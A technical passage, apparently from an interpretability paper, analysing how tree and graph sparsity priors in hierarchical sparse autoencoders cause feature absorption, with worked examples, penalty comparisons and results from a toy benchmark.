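Mutual exclusion removes far more supports than dependence does. If a child can be active only when its parent is, a parent with 16 children has 65,537 permitted supports. Further limiting the parent to at most one active child reduces this to 18: one with everything inactive, one with only the parent active, and 16 with the parent and one child active.

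Exclusion is reasonable when the children are alternatives within one facet, such as breeds of dog, but the children that H-SAE learns are not always alternatives. One of its airport features has separate children for US airports and for airport size. A text about a large US airport involves both, but H-SAE can use only one. Even true alternatives can occur together, as when a sentence compares a corgi with a greyhound.

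Some of the data used to test SAEs is built on the same assumption. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so that researchers can check exactly which ones an SAE recovers. In the standard version, 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees. A child is active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together, on the grounds that an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. In the paper's tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Users can change the settings, but no feature in the standard trees has two parents, so a good score on the standard version is not evidence that an SAE can handle a concept like "whale".

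## What a single tree does to a feature with two parents

The third premise of the case for graphs is that a tree prior distorts features that have several parents. A small example shows how this can happen. Let m, s and w be directions of length one, at right angles to one another. They stand for "mammal", "sea creature" and whatever whales do not share with other marine mammals. The inputs are

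dog = m

cod = s

whale = m + s + w.

The tree puts the whale feature under the mammal feature and leaves the sea-creature feature on its own.

### Two dictionaries for a whale

Dictionary A contains m, s and w. It rebuilds a whale from three active features, each with a coefficient of 1, so the L1 cost is 3. Dictionary B contains m, s and (s + w)/√2. Its third direction already includes the sea-creature direction, so two active features are enough:

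m + √2 × (s + w)/√2 = m + s + w.

The L1 penalty is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct dogs and cod perfectly from one feature each, and both satisfy the tree constraint, since the mammal feature is active on every whale. A sparsity penalty therefore favours B, whether it counts active features or sums their coefficients. But in B the sea-creature feature is active on cod and inactive on whales, so anyone who uses it to find sea creatures will miss the whales.

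An SAE can easily implement B. Its encoder can compute the sea-creature coefficient from the direction s − w, which gives 1 on a cod and 1 − 1 = 0 on a whale. This requires the encoder and decoder to use different directions for the same feature. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the study that first described absorption, tested SAEs whose encoder and decoder must use the same direction for each feature. In toy models, these SAEs recovered parents and children correctly when they had at least as many learned features as true ones. With fewer, they mixed parents into their children, and they showed similar problems on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

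### Which absorption the tree prevents

The whale feature could also absorb "mammal", or both parents at once. The table gives the value of Ω for a whale in each case, where Ω is the tree penalty of Jenatton and colleagues with all weights equal to one.

| Absorbed parent | Features active on a whale | L1 | Ω | Obeys the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (dictionary A) | mammal, sea creature, whale | 3.00 | 3.41 | yes |
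| sea creature (dictionary B) | mammal, whale | 2.41 | 3.15 | yes |
| mammal | sea creature, whale | 2.41 | 3.83 | no |
| both | whale | 1.73 | 3.46 | no |

Without a tree, absorbing both parents gives the lowest penalty. The tree rule forbids this, because the whale feature would be active without the mammal feature. The tree penalty has a similar effect. Fully absorbing "mammal" now gives a higher penalty than the faithful dictionary, but fully absorbing "sea creature" still gives a lower one, because the tree has no link from "sea creature" to "whale".

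Even the mammal feature can still undergo soft absorption. A strict gate, as in Tree SAE, requires it to be active on whales but allows the activation to be weak, so the L1 penalty keeps falling towards 1.73 as the whale direction includes more of m.

B wins even under a weak penalty, because it adds no reconstruction error. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different effect, in which one shared direction such as "fruit" replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. That shared direction leaves an error of α² for each of k active children but needs only one active feature rather than k. With a penalty of λ per active feature, it gives a lower total loss when λ + α²k < λk, or λ > α²k/(k − 1). In simulations, this formula predicted the switching point to within 15%. The whale example has no such threshold, so lowering the penalty weakens the incentive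 for B without removing it.

The missing link is also hard to find afterwards, because in B no input activates both the sea-creature feature and the whale feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports this pattern in the first-letter spelling test. Across 31 SAEs, it found 7,067 features that had absorbed a letter, and none was active only where the letter's own feature was active. In one case, the feature for "s" was inactive on 682 test tokens where a feature for "st" was active instead.

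The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. However, this result follows largely from the paper's definition, which requires an absorbing feature to stand in for the letter's feature on at least three tokens. Such a feature cannot be contained in the one it replaces. The figures describe the dictionary after absorption, so the underlying concepts may still be nested.

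### How nested reconstruction protects the second parent

Several tree designs have another safeguard, which does not depend on the tree. In a Matryoshka SAE and in Tree SAE, the general features must also reconstruct the activation without the specific ones. Suppose the mammal and sea-creature features are in the first group and the whale feature is in the second. On a whale, the first group of dictionary A leaves out only w, an error of 1. In B, the sea-creature feature is inactive, so the first group leaves out s + w, an error of 2. B's L1 norm is 0.59 lower, but its reconstruction loss is 1 higher, so A has the lower total loss unless the penalty weight λ is above about 1.7. H-SAE weights the error of its top-level features by only 0.1, which lowers this threshold to about 0.17.

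This safeguard works only if the second parent is in an earlier group than the child. If "sea creature" and "whale" are in the same group, the first group's error is 2 in both dictionaries, and B wins again.

Early groups can also blend their features with those of later groups. *Broken Latents* gives an extreme case, an SAE with a single feature. In the data, a parent was present on 30% of inputs, and each of its two children was present on 40% of those. The SAE learned a mixture of all three. According to the post, the problem should be milder when the parent is mostly present without any particular child.

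HSAE reconstructs the activation separately with each of its dictionaries, so a whale feature in a larger dictionary cannot replace the sea-creature feature in a smaller one. But HSAE also penalises the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's. If the whale feature is under "mammal" and no child of "sea creature" is active on whales, the sea-creature feature incurs this penalty whenever it activates on a whale. The penalty would disappear if the feature stopped activating on whales, but its weight is only 0.01, so it probably matters little when the smaller dictionary needs that feature to reconstruct them.

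### Four ways to fit a whale into a tree

Absorption is one of four things that can happen to a concept with two parents. The outcome depends on how much the design assumes beyond the tree.

| Outcome | Effect on whales | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| One parent is dropped | all three features are active, but "whale" has no link to "sea creature" | each feature has at most one parent |
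| The second parent is absorbed | the sea-creature feature is silent | a child needs its one parent, and the loss rewards sparsity |
| The concept is duplicated | there is a whale feature under each parent | each parent has a private dictionary |
| The feature moves to the top level | the whale feature has no parent | features may go without a parent |

**A dropped parent** is the mildest outcome, because the sea-creature feature still works and only the record of its link to whales is missing. This happens in any tree, including one that a researcher draws after training. Shen and colleagues argue that such omissions can mislead people who navigate a dictionary by its links. Someone who follows the links down from "sea creature" will miss whales, but can still find them by checking which inputs activate the sea-creature feature.

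The choice of parent may also be arbitrary. If a whale feature is equally similar to both parents, small changes during training determine which one it gets. HSAE's parent-child loss then pulls the whale feature towards the chosen parent, which makes the same choice more likely at the next update.

**Absorption.** Here the sea-creature feature becomes unreliable, as in dictionary B. If siblings also exclude each other, as in H-SAE, this can be unavoidable. Suppose "mammal" and "sea creature" are both children of "animal", and only one child can be active at a time. One of them must be inactive on whales, whatever the sparsity penalty. Reconstructing a whale completely requires a third child of "animal" with the direction m + s + w, and when that child is active, the other two are not. In H-SAE this problem affects only features below the top level, since any two top-level features can be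 active together.

In a design with private dictionaries, "mammal" cannot share its whale feature with "sea creature", so each may learn its own copy. H-SAE makes this easy because every active parent keeps its strongest child, and both parents are active on a whale. Reconstructing the whale requires w only once, so the two copies can split it in any proportion. If they split it equally, a researcher who removes one copy to test what the whale feature does will remove only half of it.

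HSAE assigns no parent to the 20% of features that match their best parent least well. This rule may particularly affect features with several parents. If a feature's direction is made of equal parts of one parent and something specific to the feature, its cosine similarity with that parent is 0.71. With two parents, the similarity to each falls to 0.58, and with three, to 0.50. Having two good parents could therefore put a whale feature among the weakest matches.

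*Tree SAE* moves features to the top level for a different reason: they have almost never been active. The move frees a whale feature from a gate that rarely opened, but it also removes the mammal feature's protection, so the whale feature can again absorb both parents, with an L1 penalty of 1.73.

### The cost of duplication

A few duplicates, such as two whale features, are cheap. The cost grows quickly when whole classifications cross each other. Take k facets with v values each, such as ancestry, habitat and diet with ten values apiece. Separate trees need one node per value, or kv in total. A single tree repeats every value of one facet under each value of the facet above it, so it needs

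v + v² + … + vᵏ

nodes. For three facets of ten values, that is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 nodes, compared with 30. A fourth facet raises the totals to 11,110 and 40, and the larger number would fill two-thirds of a dictionary of 16,384 features.

These totals apply only if every combination occurs. The four animals in the earlier table cover only four of the six combinations of ancestry and habitat, so a single tree for them needs 3 + 4 = 7 nodes and separate trees need 3 + 2 = 5. Real data probably fall somewhere in between, since some combinations, such as starfish that live on land, do not occur.

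The copies also divide the training data. In the tree with 1,110 nodes, each value of the third facet appears in 100 places, so each copy gets on average only 1% of that value's examples. Someone who wants every case of "eats plants" has to find all 100 copies and combine them. The limited size of the dictionary discourages copying, but a sparsity penalty does not, because an input activates one feature per facet either way.

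### Cutting a graph down to a tree

In *YOLO9000*, Redmon and Farhadi (2016) wanted to train one image-recognition system on two collections of images, one with general labels such as "dog" and another with specific ones such as "Norfolk terrier". They related the labels using WordNet, where "dog" is both a kind of canine and a kind of domestic animal, so the labels form a graph rather than a tree. To keep the problem simple, they dropped the extra parents, which reduced the graph to a tree they called WordTree.

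They began with the concepts that have only one path up to "physical object" and added those paths to the tree. Then, for each remaining concept, they chose the path that added the fewest new links.

Under this rule, a concept's parent depends on which other concepts are in the collection. Foxes and wolves are canines but not domestic animals. If the collection includes them, the path through "canine" is already in the tree when "dog" is added, so putting "dog" there takes only one new link. In a collection with no other canines, the path through "domestic animal" could take fewer new links.

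WordTree starts from 1,000 image categories and adds 369 broader ones. At each node, the system divides a total probability of 1 among the children, and the probability of a category is the product along its path:

P(Norfolk terrier) = P(Norfolk terrier | terrier) × P(terrier | hunting dog) × … × P(animal | physical object).

During training, each image also receives the labels above its own in the tree, so a Norfolk terrier counts as a dog and a mammal. It does not count as a domestic animal, because that category is not on its path. If "domestic animal" remains elsewhere in the tree, the categories where the two paths divide compete for the same probability, so each picture of a dog trains the system to reject the label "domestic animal" for it.

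With the tree, the system chose the right category for 71.9% of images, compared with 72.9% for the same network without it. Redmon and Farhadi considered this a marginal drop, given the 369 extra concepts. But the test measures only how often the system picks the right one of the original 1,000 categories. The system can do that without representing dogs as domestic animals, so the score does not measure what the tree lost.

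Other researchers have reduced the same graph to a tree in different ways. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) kept the longest path to the top and broke ties by choosing the path that added the fewest nodes. They then had to correct the tree by hand, because bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights had ended up under abstract concepts instead of physical ones. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* also prefers the deepest parent but breaks ties alphabetically. These rules are reasonable ways to get a usable tree, but none of them tests which parent matters more to the concept.

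Shen and colleagues made a similar cut with the features of a Matryoshka SAE they trained on Gemma-2-2B. They linked the features both in a graph, which kept every parent whose similarity to the child exceeded a threshold, and in a tree, which kept only the most similar parent. They then checked on new text whether the parents still predicted the child. Among features with one recorded parent, 60% passed this check in the graph and 48% in the tree. The tree's group includes features that had several parents in the graph, which may explain the difference.

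Two further tests checked whether the child adds anything to the reconstruction and whether a language model rates the features' meanings as related. Only 25% of the relations in the graph and 22% in the tree passed all three tests. For this dictionary, the poor quality of the links did more harm than cutting the graph down to a tree.

### A test with known parents

Nobody knows the true parents of features in a real language model, so Shen and colleagues also built a toy model in which the parents are known. It has 24 features in 24 dimensions. Eight have no parent, eight have one and eight have two, and a child can be present only if all its parents are. Each two-parent feature has a target frequency of 0.3% of inputs, compared with 3% for features with one parent and 20% for those with none.

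The researchers scored each method on how many features it recovered and on how many features received exactly the right set of parents. A learned feature counted as a match if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the true one. The researchers also prepared 32 decoys, plausible but wrong answers that a good method should reject:

- 4 pairs of features that often occur together but are not parent and child,
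- 12 links to a more distant ancestor, such as a grandparent,
- 16 incomplete parent sets, each naming only one of a feature's two parents.

AG-SAE, the researchers' own method, learns a graph along with the dictionary. These are the results for all five methods:

| Method | Variance explained | Features recovered (of 24) | Correct: no parent (of 8) | Correct: one parent (of 8) | Correct: two parents (of 8) | Decoys rejected (of 32) |
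|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 1.00 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.92 | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tree SAE | 0.91 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| HSAE | 0.99 | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 1.00 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

The standard and Matryoshka SAEs produce no links, so they score only on the features without parents. Tree SAE and HSAE got none of the two-parent sets right, which was certain in advance because both methods allow each feature only one parent.

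The one-parent features are more informative because a tree can represent them perfectly. An ideal tree would get 16 of the 24 parent sets right, but HSAE got 10 and Tree SAE got 8. Any tree must get the other 8 wrong, so 6 of HSAE's 14 errors and 8 of Tree SAE's 16 were avoidable. The limit to one parent therefore explains only about half of the failures.

The two methods also seem to have failed for different reasons. HSAE recovered nearly all the features but linked most of them incorrectly. Tree SAE recovered only 10 features, and a parent set can be correct only if both the child and its parents are found. Tree SAE's strict gate may be partly responsible, because a child under the wrong parent is inactive on most of the inputs it should represent. But the Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate, also missed five features.

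The decoy scores are harder to interpret because a higher score does not always mean a more useful tree. A tree that gives each two-parent feature one of its true parents accepts eight of the 32 decoys and rejects 24, fewer than either HSAE or Tree SAE rejects. It could reject all 32 by giving those features no parent, but a reader would then learn less from it.

The toy model also provides little evidence that sparsity leads to absorption of the second parent. If the directions were at right angles and equally strong, the whale direction of dictionary B would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with w, too low to count as a match. Yet the standard SAE recovered every feature. This is probably because the SAEs in these experiments use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features and has no further sparsity penalty. Dictionary B has no advantage if that number is large enough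 for all the features present, which is easy to achieve here because the toy inputs contain only about 1.4 features on average.

This condition is much harder to meet in real models. On Gemma-2-2B, Luo and colleagues found that HSAE explained 71% of the variance with 50 active features, 74% with 80 and 76% with 100. Because the explained variance kept rising, the SAE could still use more features than it was allowed, and combining two of them would make room for another.

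Shen and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, and the test suits the method closely. AG-SAE searches for sets of parents that are all active with the child, and the toy model generates its data by the same rule. AG-SAE also compares each set with its smaller subsets, and such subsets make up half of the decoys. The test shows that AG-SAE can recover a graph under favourable conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage a tree does in a language model.

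### When a single tree is harmless

A tree does no harm to concepts that have only one parent. For the others, the harm depends largely on how the researcher uses the tree. If people use it only to browse a finished dictionary, a missing link removes one route to the feature but leaves the feature intact. Someone who studies how a model represents animal ancestry may not need the link from whales to the sea.

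If the tree also shapes training, the harm depends on what share of the second parent's inputs contain the absorbed child. Suppose whales appear in 1% of the inputs about sea creatures. A sea-creature feature that does not fire on whales still covers the other 99%, which is good enough for most purposes. But seals, dolphins and penguins can also each have a feature placed under a parent other than sea creatures. If 50 such features each absorb a different 1% of the inputs, the sea-creature feature misses half of them.

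Rare exceptions also matter more in some applications than in others. Suppose a monitor relies on a feature for deceptive statements, and the tree puts "false medical advice" under "medical advice". The deception feature could then fail to activate on false medical advice and still score well on average, because most deceptive statements are about something else.

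## Sparsity penalties that allow several parents

The fourth premise of the case for graphs is that a graph prior corrects the distortions a tree prior causes. Adding a link from "sea creature" to "whale" affects training only if the link becomes a penalty in the loss or a hard limit on what can be active. There are several ways to do this. Statisticians developed most of them, usually to choose which variables a predictive model should include.

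### All parents or any parent

A child with two parents might need both of them to be active, or only one. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, call these requirements strong and weak hierarchy. More descriptive names are the all-parents rule and the any-parent rule. For mammal (M), sea creature (S) and whale (W), the rules differ only on supports that contain W:

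| Support | Tree with W under M | All-parents rule | Any-parent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W} | no | no | no |
| {M, W} | yes | no | yes |
| {S, W} | no | no | yes |
| {M, S, W} | yes | yes | yes |
| Permitted in total (of 8) | 6 | 5 | 7 |

A graph with the all-parents rule is stricter than a tree. There are more graphs than trees to choose from, but once the graph is fixed, each extra link adds a condition the child has to meet. For a child with k parents, the all-parents rule permits 2ᵏ + 1 supports, a tree that keeps only one of the parents permits 3 × 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the any-parent rule permits 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. With three parents, that makes 9, 12 and 15 of the 16 possible supports.

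The all-parents rule suits "whale", since every whale is both a mammal and a sea creature. The any-parent rule suits a concept whose instances need to belong to only one of several categories. An enzyme, for example, can be a protein or an RNA molecule, so the all-parents rule would wrongly keep an enzyme feature inactive on most enzymes. But neither "protein" nor "RNA molecule" is a parent of "enzyme" in the sense used so far, because neither applies to every enzyme. The two rules therefore need different kinds of link, and a graph that contains both must record the kind of each link.

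False links do more damage under the all-parents rule. Suppose a graph correctly puts "dog" under "mammal" but also wrongly puts it under "pet". The dog feature then cannot activate on a stray dog unless the pet feature activates too, whereas under the any-parent rule only the mammal feature needs to be active.

Many statisticians insist on the all-parents rule for interactions, which are terms that multiply two variables. One reason is that whether a parent is missing from a model can depend on where a variable's zero is set. Suppose a model contains the product X₁X₂ but not X₁ alone. If we measure X₂ from a different zero, as when switching from Celsius to kelvins, the product becomes X₁(X₂ + b) = X₁X₂ + bX₁, which includes X₁ alone. Leaving X₁ out therefore makes sense only if the original zero was special. This argument does not apply to features, whose zero is special because it means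 that the concept is absent. For features, the case for the all-parents rule has to rest on the concepts themselves, as it does for whales.

Bien and colleagues make another argument that applies better, which is that a model that reuses the same variables needs fewer measurements. They predicted whether olive oils came from Southern Apulia using the concentrations of eight fatty acids. With five nonzero coefficients, models that followed the all-parents rule used four of the acids on average, compared with six for models without the rule. Similarly, a dictionary that describes whales partly through "mammal" and "sea creature" reuses directions that a reader already understands.

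### Two penalties for the same rule

*Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (Yan and Bien, 2015) compares two penalties that lead to the all-parents rule on a DAG. Both are convex, so an algorithm looking for the best code for a given dictionary can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

The first extends the tree penalty described earlier, which groups each feature with all its descendants. In the graph, the groups are {M, W}, {S, W} and {W}. Setting {S, W} to zero removes "whale" along with "sea creature", so "whale" cannot remain if either parent is removed.

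The second penalty uses groups of ancestors. Each feature's group contains itself and everything above it, which gives {M}, {S} and {M, S, W}. The penalty splits the code z into pieces, one for each group:

Ω(z) = min Σ w_g‖v_g‖,

where w_g is the weight of group g, the pieces v_g must add up to z, and each piece must be zero outside its own group. Only the piece for {M, S, W} can contain "whale". Once that piece is in use, small coefficients for "mammal" and "sea creature" add almost nothing to its length, so both parents activate easily, as "mammal" does under the tree penalty.

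A common choice of weight is the square root of the group's size. If all three coefficients of a whale equal 1, the descendant penalty is √2 × √2 + √2 × √2 + 1 = 5 on the graph. On the tree, where "sea creature" has no descendants, it is √2 × √2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The ancestor penalty is √3 × √3 = 3 on the graph and √2 × √2 + 1 = 3 on the tree. The same calculation for the other animals gives:

| Animal | Descendant groups, tree | Descendant groups, graph | Ancestor groups, tree or graph |
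|---|---|---|---|
| Dog {M} | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Cod {S} | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Seal {M, S} | 2.41 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Whale {M, S, W} | 4 | 5 | 3 |

With descendant groups, the second link raises the penalty on every sea creature, including cod, because the group for "sea creature" grows and gets a larger weight. A training procedure that chose links by minimising this penalty would therefore favour a tree even if the graph were correct. Ancestor groups don't have this bias here, because their penalty equals the ordinary L1 penalty for all four animals.

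Neither penalty produces the any-parent rule. Bien and colleagues obtain it for interactions by splitting the child's coefficient into two parts and tying each part to one parent, so the child can be active when either parent is. This resembles the duplicated whale features described earlier, except that the two parts share one direction and count as one feature.

### Shrinkage deep in the hierarchy

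Both penalties shrink coefficients towards zero, but descendant groups shrink those of specific features more, because a feature's coefficient appears in an additional group for each of its ancestors.

Yan and Bien give exact formulas for one parent with one child. Suppose both coefficients would be 1 without a penalty, and the penalty strength is λ = 0.3. Descendant groups with equal weights shrink the parent to 0.75 and the child to 0.53. Ancestor groups with square-root weights shrink both to 0.70.

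For a chain of features, Yan and Bien prove that the extra shrinkage from descendant groups grows at least exponentially with the number of steps between two features. With ancestor groups, the relative sizes of the coefficients stay within a constant factor, however long the chain. In one illustration, where the coefficients fall in a straight line over 50 levels, ancestor groups preserve that pattern, while descendant groups cut off the deeper levels too early.

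Multiple parents make this worse, because the number of ancestors can grow much faster than the number of levels. A feature three levels below the top of a tree has three ancestors. If every feature had two parents and no ancestors were shared, it would have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 ancestors, and its coefficient would count in the penalty 15 times instead of four. Real concepts share many ancestors, so the number would usually be lower. Smaller weights for deeper features largely correct the problem but make the penalty harder to compute. Yan and Bien add that heavy shrinkage can help when the true model is very sparse.

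With ancestor groups, finding the best way to split the code usually takes many iterations. In *A first-order optimization algorithm for statistical learning with hierarchical sparsity structure*, Zhang, Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2020) developed a method for large DAGs that can process the groups in parallel, and proved that its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

### Covering a support with paths

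Some graph penalties have a different aim, which is to keep the active features connected. Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Supervised Feature Selection in Graphs with Path Coding Penalties and Network Flows*, had gene networks in mind, where a few connected groups of genes are easier to interpret than many isolated ones. A path in their method follows links from parent to child, and its cost is

γ + number of features on the path,

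where γ is a fixed cost per path. The penalty is the lowest total cost of a set of paths that covers the support. If γ is zero, this is just the number of active features. A larger γ favours supports that a few long paths can cover.

Trying every path would take too long. A graph with ten levels of two features, each linked to both features on the next level, has only 20 features but 1,024 paths from top to bottom. Mairal and Yu instead send a flow from a source above the graph to a sink below it, require at least one unit to pass through every active feature, and give each link a weight. Since a DAG has no loops, any such flow breaks down into paths, so the flow with the lowest total weight gives the cover with the lowest total weight. Standard algorithms find this flow in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size.

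However, path coding strengthens the incentive for absorption when a concept has two parents. No path contains both "mammal" and "sea creature", because neither is above the other, so covering a whale's active features takes two paths and gives a penalty of 2γ + 3. If the whale feature absorbs "sea creature", one path covers the remaining support {M, W} and the penalty is γ + 2. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty by γ + 1, whereas it would lower a plain count of active features by only 1.

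### The price of a richer family of supports

A prior that permits more supports provides less information about which one is correct. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, measure this in bits. They give each support F a coding length cl(F), subject to

Σ 2^(−cl(F)) ≤ 1.

This condition allows every support to have its own unambiguous code word. Supports that fit the assumed structure get short code words, and the rest get long ones. The total complexity of a support is the number of active features plus cl(F).

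The condition limits how many code words can be short, so permitting more supports makes the average code word longer. If the code words for all permitted supports of M, S and W have the same length, each takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits under the all-parents rule, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits with the tree and log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits under the any-parent rule.

The differences are larger in a real dictionary. Identifying one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, so listing 40 active features separately takes 560 bits. Huang and colleagues describe a scheme that uses fewer bits for image pixels, each of which has four neighbours. It identifies one pixel in each connected region, then describes how the region grows using 5 bits per pixel. If the 40 features formed ten connected groups in a similar graph, the scheme would take 10 × 14 + 40 × 5 = 340 bits. If the graph were so wrong that it linked no two active features,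 the scheme would take 40 × 14 + 40 × 5 = 760 bits, more than listing the features separately. Denser graphs also require more bits, because the scheme uses one extra bit per feature for each additional neighbour.

These lengths affect how well one can recover a code. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a known dictionary of random directions and no noise, the number of measurements needed for exact recovery grows in proportion to the complexity of the support. In an SAE, the measurements are the dimensions of the activation, so a correct graph could let one recover more active features from an activation of the same size. But a network's directions are not random, and related concepts often have similar directions, so the result is only a rough guide for SAEs.

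### Which problems are hard to compute

Overlapping groups can make the best support very hard to find. Baldassarre, Bhan and colleagues (2013) prove in *Group-Sparse Model Selection* that choosing a fixed number of groups that together capture as much of a signal as possible is NP-hard in general. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem becomes tractable if the overlaps between groups form no loops.

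They also give a fast method for a problem closer to SAEs, choosing the best K features on a tree when a child requires its parent. The problem becomes NP-hard when each child has two parents and requires both. To see why, let each top-level feature stand for a person and each child for a pair of people who know each other, with those two people as its parents. Suppose that only the children improve the reconstruction and that ten features can be active. Six children can be active only if they have at most four parents in total, which requires four people who all know one another. Finding a large group of mutual acquaintances is a classic NP-hard problem.

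The problem becomes easy again if we penalize each active feature by a fixed amount instead of fixing the number of active features. Let s equal 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. The all-parents rule is then s_W ≤ s_M and s_W ≤ s_S. El Halabi and Cevher (2014) explain in *A totally unimodular view of structured sparsity* that, under constraints of this form, there is always a best solution in which every s is 0 or 1, even if we allow fractional values, so ordinary linear programming can find it. They also show that penalizing every group a support intersects is tractable however the groups overlap, whereas finding the minimum-weight set of groups that covers a support is NP-hard in general. Path coding is a tractable exception.

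Convex penalties avoid the search but can select the wrong groups. Baldassarre and colleagues give an example with three overlapping groups in a row, where the two outer groups cover the whole signal. The convex penalty that splits a signal into pieces, as in the ancestor method, selects all three groups unless the middle one has a large enough weight.

These hardness results have limited relevance to SAEs, because an SAE's encoder computes all the coefficients in one pass instead of searching for the best possible support. Setting a child to zero unless both parents are active is as easy as checking one parent. The tractable cases also have limited relevance, because they assume directions at right angles. When directions overlap, finding the sparsest code is generally hard even without a graph.

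### The whale under the all-parents rule

In the earlier example, where the activation for a whale was m + s + w, dictionary B saved one active feature by absorbing "sea creature" into its whale direction. The all-parents rule removes that advantage because the whale feature can be active only if both of its parents are, so every dictionary that uses the whale feature needs three active features on a whale.

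The any-parent rule does not help here, because it allows the whale feature to absorb either parent completely as long as the other stays active. It protects less than the tree, which at least keeps "mammal" active.

Even the all-parents rule sets no minimum on the parents' coefficients. Suppose the whale direction is almost exactly (m + s + w)/√3, and the mammal and sea-creature features have tiny coefficients on whales. This dictionary satisfies the rule with three active features and reconstructs whales essentially perfectly. Its L1 penalty is close to 1.73, compared with 3 for the faithful dictionary. A researcher who looks for sea creatures by applying even a modest threshold to the sea-creature feature will still miss the whales.

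Between these extremes, the whale feature can absorb a fraction a of each parent. Its direction is then w + a(m + s), rescaled to length one, and each parent has a coefficient of 1 − a. Absorption doesn't affect dogs or cod, so the table compares four penalties on a whale.

| Share absorbed | Each parent's coefficient | Whale coefficient | L1 | Descendant groups | Ancestor groups | Size penalty |
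|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.56 | 4.73 | 2.60 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.22 | 4.97 | 2.45 | 3.67 |
| almost 1 | almost 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 6.63 | 3.00 | 5.20 |

L1 favours nearly complete absorption. Descendant groups favour a share of about 0.26 and ancestor groups a share of 0.5, so both graph penalties discourage nearly complete absorption but still reward soft absorption.

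The last column comes from Bien and colleagues, who restrict the sizes of coefficients as well as the supports. They wanted the interactions that involve a variable to be no larger in total than the variable's own coefficient. That constraint is not convex, so they relaxed it to a penalty, which for a child with two parents is

max(|z_M|, |z_W|) + max(|z_S|, |z_W|) + |z_W|.

A parent weaker than its child now incurs the same penalty as one equally strong, so weakening a parent below its child's strength doesn't lower the penalty. In this example, the faithful dictionary has the lowest penalty, but this depends on the strength of the whale-specific part. If that part were half as strong as the parents, the penalty would be lowest when both parents had weakened to 0.68, the same strength as the whale feature, though they would still be clearly active.

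A penalty that favours strong parents can still have its minimum where a child is larger than its parents. *Regularizers for Structured Sparsity* (Micchelli, Morales and Pontil, 2010) presents a penalty for DAGs that equals L1 when every parent is at least as large as its children and exceeds L1 otherwise. On this small graph, it is identical to the ancestor penalty in the table, so its minimum is at a share of 0.5, where the whale coefficient is more than twice either parent's.

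Nested reconstruction, as in the Matryoshka design, helps more in this example than the two group penalties. If "mammal" and "sea creature" must also reconstruct whales without the whale feature, the loss increases by 2a² when the whale feature absorbs a share a of them. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.1, the best share is only about 0.05.

### Graphs known in advance

All these classical methods start from a known graph. Pixels have fixed neighbours, biologists supply gene networks, and the parents of an interaction are the two variables it multiplies. In an SAE, nobody knows the links beforehand, and the features have no fixed meanings until training ends.

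Specifying only the graph's shape is not enough, because training also decides which concept goes at each node. Suppose the graph has two parents and one child, and whales appear in 2% of the inputs and other sea creatures in 1%. With "whale" as the child, whales need three active features and other sea creatures need one, an average of 0.07 per input. If "whale" and "sea creature" swap positions, whales need only one feature, with the direction (m + s + w)/√3, and other sea creatures need three, two of them with tiny coefficients. The average falls to 0.05, so a penalty on the number of active features would favour the graph that makes "sea creature" a child of "whale".

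Allowing a feature to have two parents also makes the search for links much larger. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, each feature has 16,383 possible single parents but about 134 million possible pairs. Shen and colleagues therefore learn the graph along with the dictionary, updating each in turn until both stop changing.

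## Learning a feature graph together with the dictionary

AG-SAE found every parent in the toy model, but real activations are harder because nobody knows the true graph and the features change during training. Shen and colleagues start, as HSAE does, with four separate SAEs that each reconstruct the same activations. The SAEs have between 2,048 and 16,384 features each, 30,720 in total. After some ordinary training, AG-SAE alternates between choosing every feature's parents afresh and retraining the dictionaries with the help of the resulting graph. A feature's parents can come from any of the four dictionaries.

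### Choosing a whole set of parents

For each feature c, AG-SAE shortlists 12 possible parents and considers all 298 sets of one, two or three of them. A set P must pass four tests to become a candidate parent set for c.

The coverage test requires the parents to be active together on enough of the child's inputs:

Pr(all of P active | c active) ≥ 0.40.

The support test requires the parents' contributions to add up to something like the child's. The score is

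S(c, P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²,

where the sum runs over the parents and both averages are over inputs on which the child is active. A score of 1 means that the parents together contribute exactly what the child does, and having no parents scores 0. Shen and colleagues set the minimum score just above what 99% of random or deliberately wrong parents reach, and never below 0.01.

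To pass the comparison test, P must do at least 0.001 better than every smaller set it contains, including the empty set, and every other set of the same size from the shortlist.

The last test uses inputs where the child and all its parents are active. AG-SAE reconstructs the activation from the parents alone, then from the parents and the child together. Adding the child must lower the reconstruction error by at least 0.03% of the error with no features.

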